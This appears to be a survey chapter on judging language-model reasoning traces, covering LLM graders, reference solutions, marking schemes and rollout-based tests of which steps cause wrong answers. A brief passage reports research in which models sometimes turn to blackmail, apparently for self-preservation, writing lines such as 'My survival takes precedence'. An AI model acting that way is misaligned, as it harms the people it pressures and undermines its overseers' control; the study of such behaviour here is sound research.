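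Some of these patterns may still hold after the scores are out of date. Prompted judges did worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models, which score one section after another, varied less with length but did worse overall. Most raters were better at finding calculation errors than strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A rater with this weakness would overstate the share of a model's failures that come from calculation. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models, which is a reason not to ask a model to diagnose its own failure.

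The process reward models scored low partly because of the cutoff. He et al. also used a measure that needs no cutoff, checking whether the section with the lowest score was faulty. With the smaller Qwen model, that section was faulty in 49% of traces. This is more useful than you would expect from an F1 of 29%, at least for someone who already knows that a trace contains an error and wants to know where to look first.

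### What the correct answer adds

Anyone who studies failures on a benchmark has the correct answers, and it seems sensible to give them to the rater. Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving the eight raters the correct answer, described as "known correct", and warning them that a solution with the right answer could still contain a false step. The table gives averages over the raters, and its last four rows break down the faulty traces.

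| | No answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Sensitivity | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Specificity | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Rater names the first error | 0.261 | 0.379 |
| Rater names an earlier step | 0.147 | 0.110 |
| Rater names a later step | 0.209 | 0.347 |
| Rater misses the error | 0.383 | 0.165 |

The certified answer made the raters much better at detecting errors, but many of the new detections pointed to a step after the first error. This would happen if the raters worked backward from a conclusion that contradicted the certified answer, although the experiment can't confirm that they did. An answer that the prompt described as unverified had a smaller effect, and the raters' balanced accuracy with it was 0.712.

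The gain came from traces with wrong answers, where sensitivity rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces that reached the right answer but contained an error, sensitivity fell from about 0.52 to 0.44. With so few traces, the fall could be due to chance (the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.196 to +0.030), but there is no sign of a gain. The same split appeared when the raters gave one verdict before seeing the answer and another after. They changed their verdicts on 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had passed, but only 18.0% of the faulty right-answer traces.

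A rater doesn't have to read any reasoning to benefit in this way. Consider a rule that flags a trace exactly when its final answer differs from the correct one. It catches all 83 traces with wrong answers and none of the 24 faulty traces with right answers, so

sensitivity = 83 / 107 = 0.776.

It raises no false alarms on the 130 sound traces, because all of them have right answers. Its specificity is therefore 1, and

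balanced accuracy = (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888.

This is well above the raters' average of 0.796 with the same information, even though the rule can't locate any errors. The rule's score also depends on the mix of traces, and would be 0.5 if every faulty trace had reached the right answer.

Qwen3 32B did little better than guessing without the certified answer. With the answer, it caught 96.2% of the wrong-answer traces, close to the 98.8% that Claude Fable 5 caught. A test that supplies the answer can therefore make a weak rater look almost as good as a strong one.

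When a trace has failed, we already know that its answer is wrong, so flagging an error adds almost no information. Exact localization is the useful measure, and 0.379 is low. But some of the mismatches come from the labels, since the physicists often chose different steps. On 19 traces, the physicist and the models that helped label the data chose the same first error as the final standard. The raters' exact localization on those traces was 0.382 without the certified answer and 0.632 with it. The answer seems to help raters find errors when the location is clear, though 19 traces are too few for a precise estimate.

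### Certifying a wrong answer

Traces with right and wrong answers differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't establish that the raters were checking conclusions. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that kept each trace the same and changed only the answer the researchers certified as correct. Seven of the raters took part. The researchers left out Kimi K3 because its fixed settings make its verdicts vary from run to run.

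They took 82 traces that had a wrong answer and told the raters that this answer was correct. In the pen problem, this would mean giving the rater Trace A, which answers 7, and telling it that 7 is right. The share of traces flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the raters were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. Even the better raters flagged fewer traces when given the wrong answer than when given none. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%, and Claude Fable 5 from 83% to 19%.

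The raters even dropped errors they could find. In 177 traces, a rater had named the exact step where the error occurred without seeing an answer. The raters passed only 2 of these traces when the researchers certified the true answer, but passed 98 when the researchers certified the trace's own wrong answer.

The researchers also did the reverse, taking 50 sound traces and certifying a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In the pen problem, this would mean showing a rater a flawless solution with a certificate for 7. The share of flagged traces rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 new flags (82.9%), the rater blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion, although those steps contain no error according to the reference labels.

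A rater can reasonably rely on a certificate, because a trace that reaches a different answer from one known to be correct must have gone wrong somewhere. But the certificate doesn't show which step is wrong, and the raters named one anyway. This matters because benchmark answers are sometimes wrong, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam found. If a model reasons correctly but its answer doesn't match the benchmark's, a rater that relies on the benchmark will probably give a plausible explanation of what is wrong with a specific step, even though the model made no error.

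### Reference solutions and marking schemes

A complete reference solution gives a rater more information than a final answer, because it contains steps to compare. The best evidence about its value comes from mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to match. Graders usually score each proof from 0 to 7, as in olympiads.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts graded them using a marking scheme for each problem, which lists the points each part of a proof earns. One scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps, and caps the score at 5 if the proof of a key lemma is flawed. Six models then graded the same proofs with different amounts of help. The table shows the average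 distance in points between a model's grade and the experts'.

| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A reference solution reduced the error for every model, and a marking scheme reduced it more. Five of the six models had lower error with the scheme alone than with both, though most of these differences are small. With neither, all six gave higher grades than the experts, by 0.9 to 2.6 points on average. With both, o3's average grade almost exactly matched the experts' average.

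These results are compatible with the swap experiment. A marking scheme lists the intermediate results a proof has to establish, so a grader has to look for them in the text. But the experts had used the same schemes, though they could also credit other valid approaches. The scheme therefore gave a model the experts' standard as well as help with the mathematics, and some of the improvement may come from having that standard.

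The evidence in *REFGRADER* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem because the grader writes its own marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro first groups the reference solutions by method and picks the group closest to the proof. It then breaks the matching solution into its main ideas, divides 7 points among them, and grades the proof. The researchers tested this on olympiad proofs from two collections and compared the results with human grades. The first row below shows how far the human grades lie from their own average, which is the error from giving every proof the average grade.

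| Grader | Error on MathArena proofs | Error on IMO Shortlist proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade for every proof | 1.87 | 1.68 |
| Model with no help | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Model with a similar reference solution | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Model with the solution and its own scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |

Without help, the model was less accurate than a constant guess. It could tell complete proofs from incomplete ones, but it gave incomplete proofs too many points and almost never scored them below 3. Adding a reference solution made little difference on one collection and a modest difference on the other. The model needed the marking scheme to recognize partial progress. Versions that divided the points more carefully, for example by how hard each idea is to think of, reduced the errors further, to as little as 1.26 and 1.19. Running the same grader several times and averaging its grades mostly didn't help,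 so the extra computation alone can't explain the improvement.

Neither study tested what happens when the reference solution is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which models given deliberately corrupted reference solutions marked correct physics as wrong. Models can therefore still depend on the reference being correct when it is a full solution, as they did in the swap experiment. A matching grade also doesn't show that a model located the error. A model can give a proof 5 points, as the experts did, but deduct the 2 points because it misidentified the faulty step.

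### Lenient graders

Later studies found that models with detailed instructions still accept many faulty proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models grade proofs at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level, using rubrics that experts had refined. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while the most lenient model, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%.

Overall pass rates don't show all of the disagreement between the models and the experts. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, close to the experts' rate. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, so its mistakes partly canceled out. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers considered the strongest grader, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Their sensitivities, in the sense used for the physics traces, were 0.62 and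 0.25.

The bias also varied by subject. Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 points too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 points lower than the experts did, apparently because they penalized proofs for leaving out steps that specialists regard as routine. If we used such graders to compare a model's weaknesses across subjects, some of the differences we found would come from the graders' bias.

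Stricter instructions had little effect. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that told it to penalize advanced theorems used without a derivation. The correlation between its grades and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and the average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. Both conditions used a rubric, so this doesn't contradict the finding that a marking scheme is better than none, but it suggests that telling a lenient grader to be strict may not be enough.

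In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models graded 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 model-written answers to the same problems, with a reference solution and a rubric for each. The table shows how often the models' grades differed from an expert's by 2 points or more.

| Grader | Model-written answers | Student answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
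| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

When a second person regraded 50 of the student answers, the two people never differed by that much, so the rubrics weren't especially ambiguous. The results are better in the column for model-written answers, which is the relevant one for reading models' traces, but even there the best grader was badly wrong on about one answer in eight.

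The researchers also examined 64 large disagreements between Gemini 3 Pro and the experts over student answers. In 26, the two differed over how many points to deduct for an error, often because the model gave partial credit for work after a miscalculation when the rubric gave none. In 20, the model was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved unusual formatting or skipped steps. Many of these disagreements are about the size of the deduction, which a grader could get wrong even after finding the right error.

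In the most recent of these studies, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors at known places in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave 48 proofs. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences in score more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. Given a reference solution and a marking scheme, all 14 models in the main comparison stayed below 0.70, the level some education researchers treat as acceptable for automated scoring. Without that help, the best model reached 0.53.

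On average, the help raised kappa by 0.06, which looks small next to the earlier results, and some smaller models did worse with it. The gain may have been small because the faulty proofs were edited versions of correct solutions. Most of such a proof will match the reference closely, so a grader that looks for similarity could miss the one place where it differs.

Ospanov and colleagues improved some graders by having the model write a justification for each grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair these justifications are, using more of its attempts on the promising ones. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary attempts, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 and reduced its average overgrading from 1.33 points to 0.34. Qwen3.5-27B's kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.57, but the model went from giving 1.89 points too many on average to giving 0.98 too few. DeepSeek V4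 Flash, which had flagged almost every physics trace, was too harsh here as well, and its kappa stayed at 0.66.

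## Testing whether the marked error caused the wrong answer

A rater who correctly marks the first error in a failed trace has found where the written argument goes wrong, but the answer may be wrong for another reason. Consider Trace D, a new attempt at the pen problem:

1. 12 × 8 = 98.
2. 98 − 15 = 73.
3. 73 ÷ 9 = 8, with 1 left over.
4. The answer is 8.

The first error is the product in step 1, which should be 96. But Trace B contains the same wrong product and still ends in the right answer. The subtraction in step 2 gives ten pens too few. This is the decisive error, because correcting it would have made the final answer right.

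Some failures have no single decisive error. If a model makes only the product 6 too large, or only the result of the subtraction 5 too large, it still gets the correct answer of nine bags. If it makes both mistakes, it gets 92 good pens and therefore ten bags.

Researchers intervene on the trace to find out which steps matter. They remove a step, insert a mistake, correct the marked step and let the model continue, or sample continuations from every point.

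### Removing steps and inserting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged only four sentences. In one test, they cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

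One question asked what share of people own at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The answer is 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

The table shows roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted |
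|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% |

On the science questions, the model usually gave the same answer whatever the trace contained, so a reader who found an error in the trace would have had little reason to blame it for a wrong answer. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' answers depended less on the trace in most of the tasks they studied.

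Removing a single step is harder to interpret, because a trace often contains the same information in several places. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the model could recover the correct answer from the other steps even after an important step was removed or altered.

The model may also write the removed idea again later in the trace. To prevent this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, removed an idea repeatedly until it stayed out. They studied a scenario in which models sometimes use blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. For each sentence in a trace that led to blackmail, they sampled 100 continuations from that point and compared the outcomes with and without the idea.

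Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements stopped reappearing after one to four removals, and the outcomes hardly changed without them, although a reader could easily take them for the cause. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. Every kind of sentence had seemed about equally important under a simpler measure that allowed the removed idea to return.

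### How difficulty changes the effect of a mistake

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) focuses on the differences between tasks that Lanham and colleagues found. Jia and Mu took traces that had led to right answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Some continuations ignored the mistake, some corrected it, and others followed it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share that ended in a wrong answer, and its accuracy column is for Google's Gemma 2 9B on the original questions. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

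| Questions | Gemma's accuracy | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, mistakes did more damage on harder questions. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason at length, followed far fewer mistakes on MMLU and BBH, and the damage to its answers didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

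The kind of mistake also differed between datasets. On GSM8K, the researchers changed numbers and operations, while on the other two datasets they inserted false claims and bad arguments. To separate the effect of the dataset from that of the kind of mistake, they ran the missing combinations on Gemma.

| Mistake | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic from BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
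| False claim or bad argument | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of mistake did more damage on the harder task. In Jia and Mu's statistical model of all their Gemma results, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of mistake for only 0.8%. But the column for hard arithmetic shows that the kind can matter a great deal when the mistake directly affects the calculation.

The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Two people checked a random sample of the continuations and judged that the model had followed the mistake in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same but the differences between them were smaller.

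So on an easy question, one mistake in the trace is usually not enough to produce a wrong answer. We can't infer from this how often the mistakes in failed traces were enough, because Jia and Mu only inserted mistakes into successful traces.

### Whether inserted text is too unnatural

If a model ignores an inserted mistake because it doesn't fit the surrounding text, the test will understate the trace's importance. Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences that expressed ideas such as doubt or ethical concern to try to stop blackmail and whistleblowing. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in another context. For comparison, the researchers had the model generate candidate sentences at the point of insertion and chose ones with the intended meaning.

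The foreign sentences had average effects near zero. The sentences the model generated in context had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the unwanted behavior. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 11.4% of those generated in context.

This is a serious problem for tests that find no effect. Some of the mistakes Gemma ignored on GSM8K might have misled it if they had looked more like its own work. But the objection doesn't explain why the same kinds of false claim did more damage on BBH than on MMLU. Jia and Mu also point out that models increasingly have to continue from text they didn't write, such as incorrect search results or another model's reasoning, and foreign text is the right test for those cases.

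### Correcting the marked step

The most direct way to test a marked error is to correct it and let the model continue. Tyen and colleagues did this for the traces in BIG-Bench Mistake. Applied to Trace A, where the model wrote 96 − 15 = 71 and answered 7, their procedure is:

1. Keep the first step, which correctly gives 96 pens.
2. Have the model write the second step again with some randomness, up to eight times, until it differs from the original.
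3. Add the new step to the trace and let the model finish without randomness.

If the model now writes 96 − 15 = 81 and answers 9, the subtraction was probably the decisive error. If it writes 81 but still answers 7, the answer must depend on something else. If it writes 96 − 15 = 79 and answers 8, the test is inconclusive, because the procedure only requires the new step to be different, not correct. Abdollahi and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of code by giving the model the correct value. However, this adds text the model might not have written.

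Even an answer of 9 isn't conclusive. Suppose we apply the same test to Trace D and replace 98 with 96 in step 1. The model then has to write the subtraction again. It will probably get 81 this time and answer 9, so we would wrongly conclude that the harmless error in the product caused the wrong answer. To rule this out, we also have to let the model continue from the uncorrected 98. If it usually answers 9 from there too, the product wasn't decisive.

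As a related control, Tyen and colleagues restarted each trace at a randomly chosen step. The table shows the share of wrong answers that became right.

| Task | Restart at the marked error | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

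Restarting at the marked error corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers as restarting at a random location, so the marked location was clearly useful. But many of the corrections might have happened with a restart elsewhere. The control is also imperfect, because a random restart before the error gives the model another chance to avoid it, and sometimes the random choice was "no mistake", which left the trace unchanged.

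In every task, more than half the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the correct location of the error. The marked errors could still have contributed to those wrong answers, since the model may have repeated the mistake in different words or made a new one later.

PaLM 2 wrote the traces and made all the repairs, but it was much worse at finding the errors. When Tyen and colleagues asked it and four other models to name the first mistake in each trace or report that there was none, PaLM 2 was right at most about 25% of the time. The best of the five, GPT-4, reached 52.9%. In simulations, the benefit of the repairs outweighed the damage to originally correct answers on most tasks once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models still struggle to find errors in harder material, such as the physics traces.

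### Measuring the effect of every step

Researchers can make this comparison at every step of a trace, without editing any text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, do so with two quantities from reinforcement learning. Let *s* be the question together with all the steps so far, and let *a* be the next step. The reward *r* is 1 if the finished trace has the outcome of interest and 0 otherwise. Then

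V(*s*) = E[*r* | *s*]

is the value, the probability of that outcome if the model continues from *s*. After the next step, the probability is

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* | *s*, *a*],

and the advantage of the step is the difference:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*).

The researchers estimate both probabilities from rollouts, which are fresh continuations sampled from the model. Here is an example with invented numbers for Trace D, where the outcome of interest is the right answer.

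| Point in the trace | Rollouts that answer 9 | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 45 of 50 | |
| After 12 × 8 = 98 | 45 of 50 | 0 |
| After 98 − 15 = 73 | 2 of 50 | −0.86 |
| After 73 ÷ 9 = 8 | 0 of 50 | −0.04 |

The first error has zero advantage, meaning it neither raises nor lowers the chance of success, while the subtraction removes almost all of that chance. Advantage can also be measured for the answer the original trace gave, whether right or wrong, which Du and colleagues call self-advantage. In Trace D, self-advantage would measure how much each step raised the probability of answering 8.

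Their main example comes from a long trace for a competition problem in geometry. At one point the model suspects an error in how it set up the problem and decides to check. Later it suspects an error in the coordinates of a particular point. The two self-checks read much alike. The first left the probability of the final answer, which was correct, unchanged, so its advantage was zero. In the second, the model discovered that a coordinate had the wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 0.52 to about 0.94. Its advantage was therefore

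0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

A jump that large is unlikely to be noise. With 50 rollouts, an estimated probability near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.10. Comparing neighboring steps therefore can't distinguish a real change of 0.1 from chance. Du and colleagues calculate that detecting a change of that size would take about 392 rollouts at each point.

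To reduce the noise, they assume that the probability stays level between jumps and combine all the rollouts on each side of a jump. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% chance that it changed the probability by more than 0.1 and if they could place the jump at exactly that step. When they selected steps using half the rollouts and tested them on the other half, 97% to 99% of the steps passed again. The method works less well when a probability rises steadily. In simulations with a steady change over five steps, it wrongly attributed the change to a single step in 81% of cases.

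### How wrong answers arrive

Du and colleagues applied this to math problems ranging in difficulty from GSM8K to the AIME competition. They tested the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions of Qwen3 with "thinking mode" off, and also tested the smallest version with it on. Thinking mode makes the traces much longer, often several hundred steps.

Wrong answers were sorted by how the model's probability of giving them had changed. The model counted as committed to an answer when at least 32 of the 50 rollouts gave it, which put its probability clearly above one half. A rise in probability counted as sudden if one step accounted for at least half of it.

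| How the wrong answer arrived | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Committed from the first step onward | 1–3% | 12.4% |
| Gradually | 39–46% | 59% |
| Suddenly | 48–56% | 24% |

So the wrong answers were rarely settled at the start, and something in the trace usually contributed to them. A single decisive step accounted for most of the shift toward the wrong answer in about half the failures with thinking off, but most failures with thinking on had no such step. A rater could still mark the first error in those traces, but correcting it might make only a small difference.

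In traces with wrong answers, statements of the final answer were more likely to be consequential than any other kind of step, with thinking on or off. Du and colleagues suggest that with thinking off, the model often produces a wrong answer at the end without building toward it. This resembles Trace C, where only the final answer is wrong. The advantage shows that the wrong answer became likely at the last step, but it doesn't explain why the model produced that number.

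### Finding consequential steps from the text

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a rater could identify the consequential steps by reading. Du and colleagues tested whether four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, could do this. Each model received the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step, and estimated the step's self-advantage. Du and colleagues also trained versions of the same models, called critics, on rollout results from other problems.

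Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so a model that never selected any would be right about 98% of the time. Instead of accuracy, the researchers ranked the steps by predicted importance and measured precision, the share of selected steps that were consequential. They averaged precision over the whole ranking (PR-AUC) and also calculated it for the top 0.5% of steps. The rollout results are noisy, so even a perfect rater would not score 1. To estimate the highest achievable score, or noise ceiling, the researchers used half the rollouts to predict the results from the other half.

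The best untrained judge had an average precision of 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. The trained critics did much better on traces that ended in wrong answers. The table gives their scores on held-out traces from the datasets they were trained on.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision of critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
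| Critics' precision in the top 0.5% | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

For wrong answers, the critics' most confident choices were almost as precise as the noise allowed, but their precision fell to about half that limit when they had to select 2% of the steps. For right answers, their choices were poor throughout, and larger critics did little better than small ones.

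These results are less encouraging for explaining failures than they look. Du and colleagues note that statements of the final answer are easy to recognize and often consequential when the answer is wrong, which may explain part of the critics' success. Self-advantage also measures which step made the wrong answer likely, but a decisive error is better defined as a step that made the right answer less likely. When the researchers repeated the test with advantage toward the correct answer, the critics' average precision over all traces was only 0.028 to 0.092, against a ceiling of 0.60. Human readers work from the same text, but their guesses about which step mattered need a separate test.

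### Other measures of a step's importance

Du and colleagues developed their approach partly in response to *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which compared several measures of a sentence's importance. The comparison used one right and one wrong trace for each of ten hard math problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

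The simplest measure is to interrupt the model before and after a sentence and force it to answer each time. This gives the most weight to calculations, but it misses sentences that start a useful line of work, because the model has to answer before doing that work.

For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20 bits, but 6 in binary is 110, so the leading digit needs only three bits and the correct total is 19. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19. Accuracy rises sharply at that sentence when measured with rollouts, but not when measured with forced answers, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

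Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning in 100 rollouts, both with and without the sentence. They compare the two sets of answers using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the distribution of answers without the sentence and *q* is the distribution with it, then

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln[*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all the answers *x*. To calculate what they call counterfactual importance, they also discard rollouts in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning. By this measure, planning and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. If this is generally true, a rater who checks only the arithmetic will often look in the wrong place.

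Unlike advantage, the KL divergence doesn't show whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose a step in the pen problem changes the model's answers in one of these ways:

| Change in the answers | Advantage toward 9 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 rises from 50% to 90%, and 7 falls from 50% to 10% | +0.40 | 0.51 |
| 9 falls from 50% to 10%, and 7 rises from 50% to 90% | −0.40 | 0.51 |
| 9 stays at 50%, 7 falls from 40% to 10%, and 8 rises from 10% to 40% | 0 | 0.42 |

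The first step helps and the second does harm, but they have the same divergence. The third replaces one wrong answer with another and also has a high divergence. Advantage is therefore the better measure for finding the step that led the model away from the right answer, while divergence is useful for finding any step that changed the model's answer.

### Necessary steps with no advantage

Advantage compares a step with what the model would normally have written, so a step that the model almost always writes has an advantage near zero, even if the answer depends on it.

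Suppose a model writes 96 − 15 = 81 in 95% of its attempts and then answers correctly 98% of the time. In the other 5%, it writes something else and succeeds only 10% of the time. Its overall chance of success before the step is

V = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.936,

so the advantage of the correct subtraction is 0.98 − 0.936 = 0.044. That is too small to count as consequential, although replacing the step would lower the chance of success by 0.88. Du and colleagues show that the two quantities have a simple relationship. If π is the probability that the model writes the step, then

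difference from the alternatives = advantage / (1 − π).

Here, 0.044 / 0.05 = 0.88.

They defend the low score by arguing that a predictable step doesn't change what we should expect the model to do. This is reasonable for a correct step, but a predictable error also gets a low score. Suppose the model writes 96 − 15 = 71 in 95% of its attempts, and succeeds 2% of the time after writing this but 98% of the time after writing anything else. Its chance of success before the step is 0.068, so the error has a small advantage of −0.048, even though correcting it would raise the chance of success by 0.96.

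Advantage can therefore identify an occasional slip but miss a mistake the model makes nearly every time. For a consistent mistake, the better test is to correct the marked step and see whether the model then succeeds. Du and colleagues didn't measure the difference from the alternatives because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same. Bogdan and colleagues try to do this with a filter, but it becomes unreliable when the model almost always writes the same thing, because few different rollouts remain.

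### Whether the results apply to larger models

Most of these experiments used small open models. Du and colleagues measured advantage in models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Jia and Mu's largest had 9 billion. One reason is the amount of computation required. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts from each sentence of a trace that long require 14,400 continuations.

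Macar and colleagues' work is an exception. They tested four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and statements about self-preservation had little effect in all of them. This is good evidence that a prominent sentence can be causally unimportant in large models too, but the scenario involved a decision about blackmail, not a calculation error.

Training may matter as much as size. Du and colleagues found similar patterns in all three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking off, but turning thinking on changed how wrong answers arose. Jia and Mu's reasoning model was the smallest of their three but followed the fewest inserted mistakes. Applying any of these percentages to a frontier model would therefore be risky.

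Larger models probably depend less on their traces for questions that are easy for them, as Lanham and colleagues' results suggest. But the failures people most want to explain usually occur on questions near the limit of a model's ability, where Jia and Mu's results suggest that its answers depend more on the written steps. Advantage is also most informative on these questions, since the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and rollouts can show where successful and failed attempts diverge.

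## What ordinary readers can tell from a trace

Most people who read a model's reasoning have no training in physics or annotation. They may want to check the argument for false steps or learn which steps the model relied on to get its answer. In recent experiments, people without special training were fairly good at finding errors in short arguments but did little better than chance at telling which steps the model relied on.

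### Finding a planted error

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 students look for errors in solutions by GPT-5. The problems came from GSM8K, BBH and HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several texts. GPT-5 solved each problem in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems for which all six answers were right. They then inserted one error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, into some of the solutions. In the pen problem, an example would be changing 96 − 15 = 81 to 96 − 15 = 71.

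Each student saw one problem in all six formats. Some versions contained an error and some did not, and the student named the faulty step or reported that there was none. The last column of the table shows how many students found each format the most helpful overall. Another five saw no difference.

| Format | Right step named in faulty traces | False alarms on sound traces | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
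| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| A plan, then its execution | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| A series of subquestions | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| A general template, then its application | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |
| Several separate attempts and a vote | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Direct answer, with no reasoning requested | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |

With plain traces, students missed the error twice and named the wrong step once. Lim and colleagues report 95.5% localization because they count only the 22 faulty traces in which a student picked a step. Exact localization, which counts the two missed errors as failures, is 87.5%.

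The most popular format, which starts with a plan, did worse on both measures. The difference in localization is too large to attribute easily to chance, but the difference in false alarms could easily be due to chance, since it is two cases against five. The preference is also slight, at 13 votes to 11. Still, the students' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, 13 chose the subquestions and 10 chose the plain traces, although the students as a group had located more errors in the plain traces.

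Several features of the experiment made the task easier than reading a real failure. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, far shorter than the traces in DeltaBench. Students saw sound and faulty solutions to the same problem, so they could notice that one disagreed with the others. The researchers also chose errors they could attribute to a single step, whereas a model's own errors can span several. The students were volunteers from courses taught by the principal investigator and may be more comfortable with technical reading than most people.

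### Telling which step the model relied on

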